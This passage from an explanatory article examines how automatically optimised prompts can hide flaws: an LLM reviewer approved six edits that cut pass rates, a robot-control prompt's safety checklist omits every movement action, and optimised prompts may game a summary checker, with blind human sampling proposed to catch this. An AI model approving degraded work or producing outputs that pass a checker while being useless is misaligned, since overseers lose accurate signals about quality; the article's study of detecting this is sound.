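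Other problems are much harder to see. An LLM reviewer in the same searches approved six edits that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected the drops only by running the revised prompts. Long prompts are also harder for people to review, since few people would carefully read 4,002 characters of instructions for one short poem.

Omissions are especially easy to miss. The checks in LAD-VF's final prompt order only one action, "Stop", although the prompt looks like a sensible safety checklist. A robot that followed the list literally would never leave a stop sign. GPT-4o supplied the movements itself in the plan that Yang and colleagues published, but a reader of the prompt could not have known in advance that it would.

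Neither of Wahi's papers measures whether reviewers catch more hacks in prompts than in trained models. For the courier company, reading the prompt is a quick first step, but someone also needs to read the summaries. A staff member could compare 30 pairs that passed the checker, each with one summary from the original prompt and one from the optimised prompt, without knowing which is which. If the new prompt makes 10% of summaries useless, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one.
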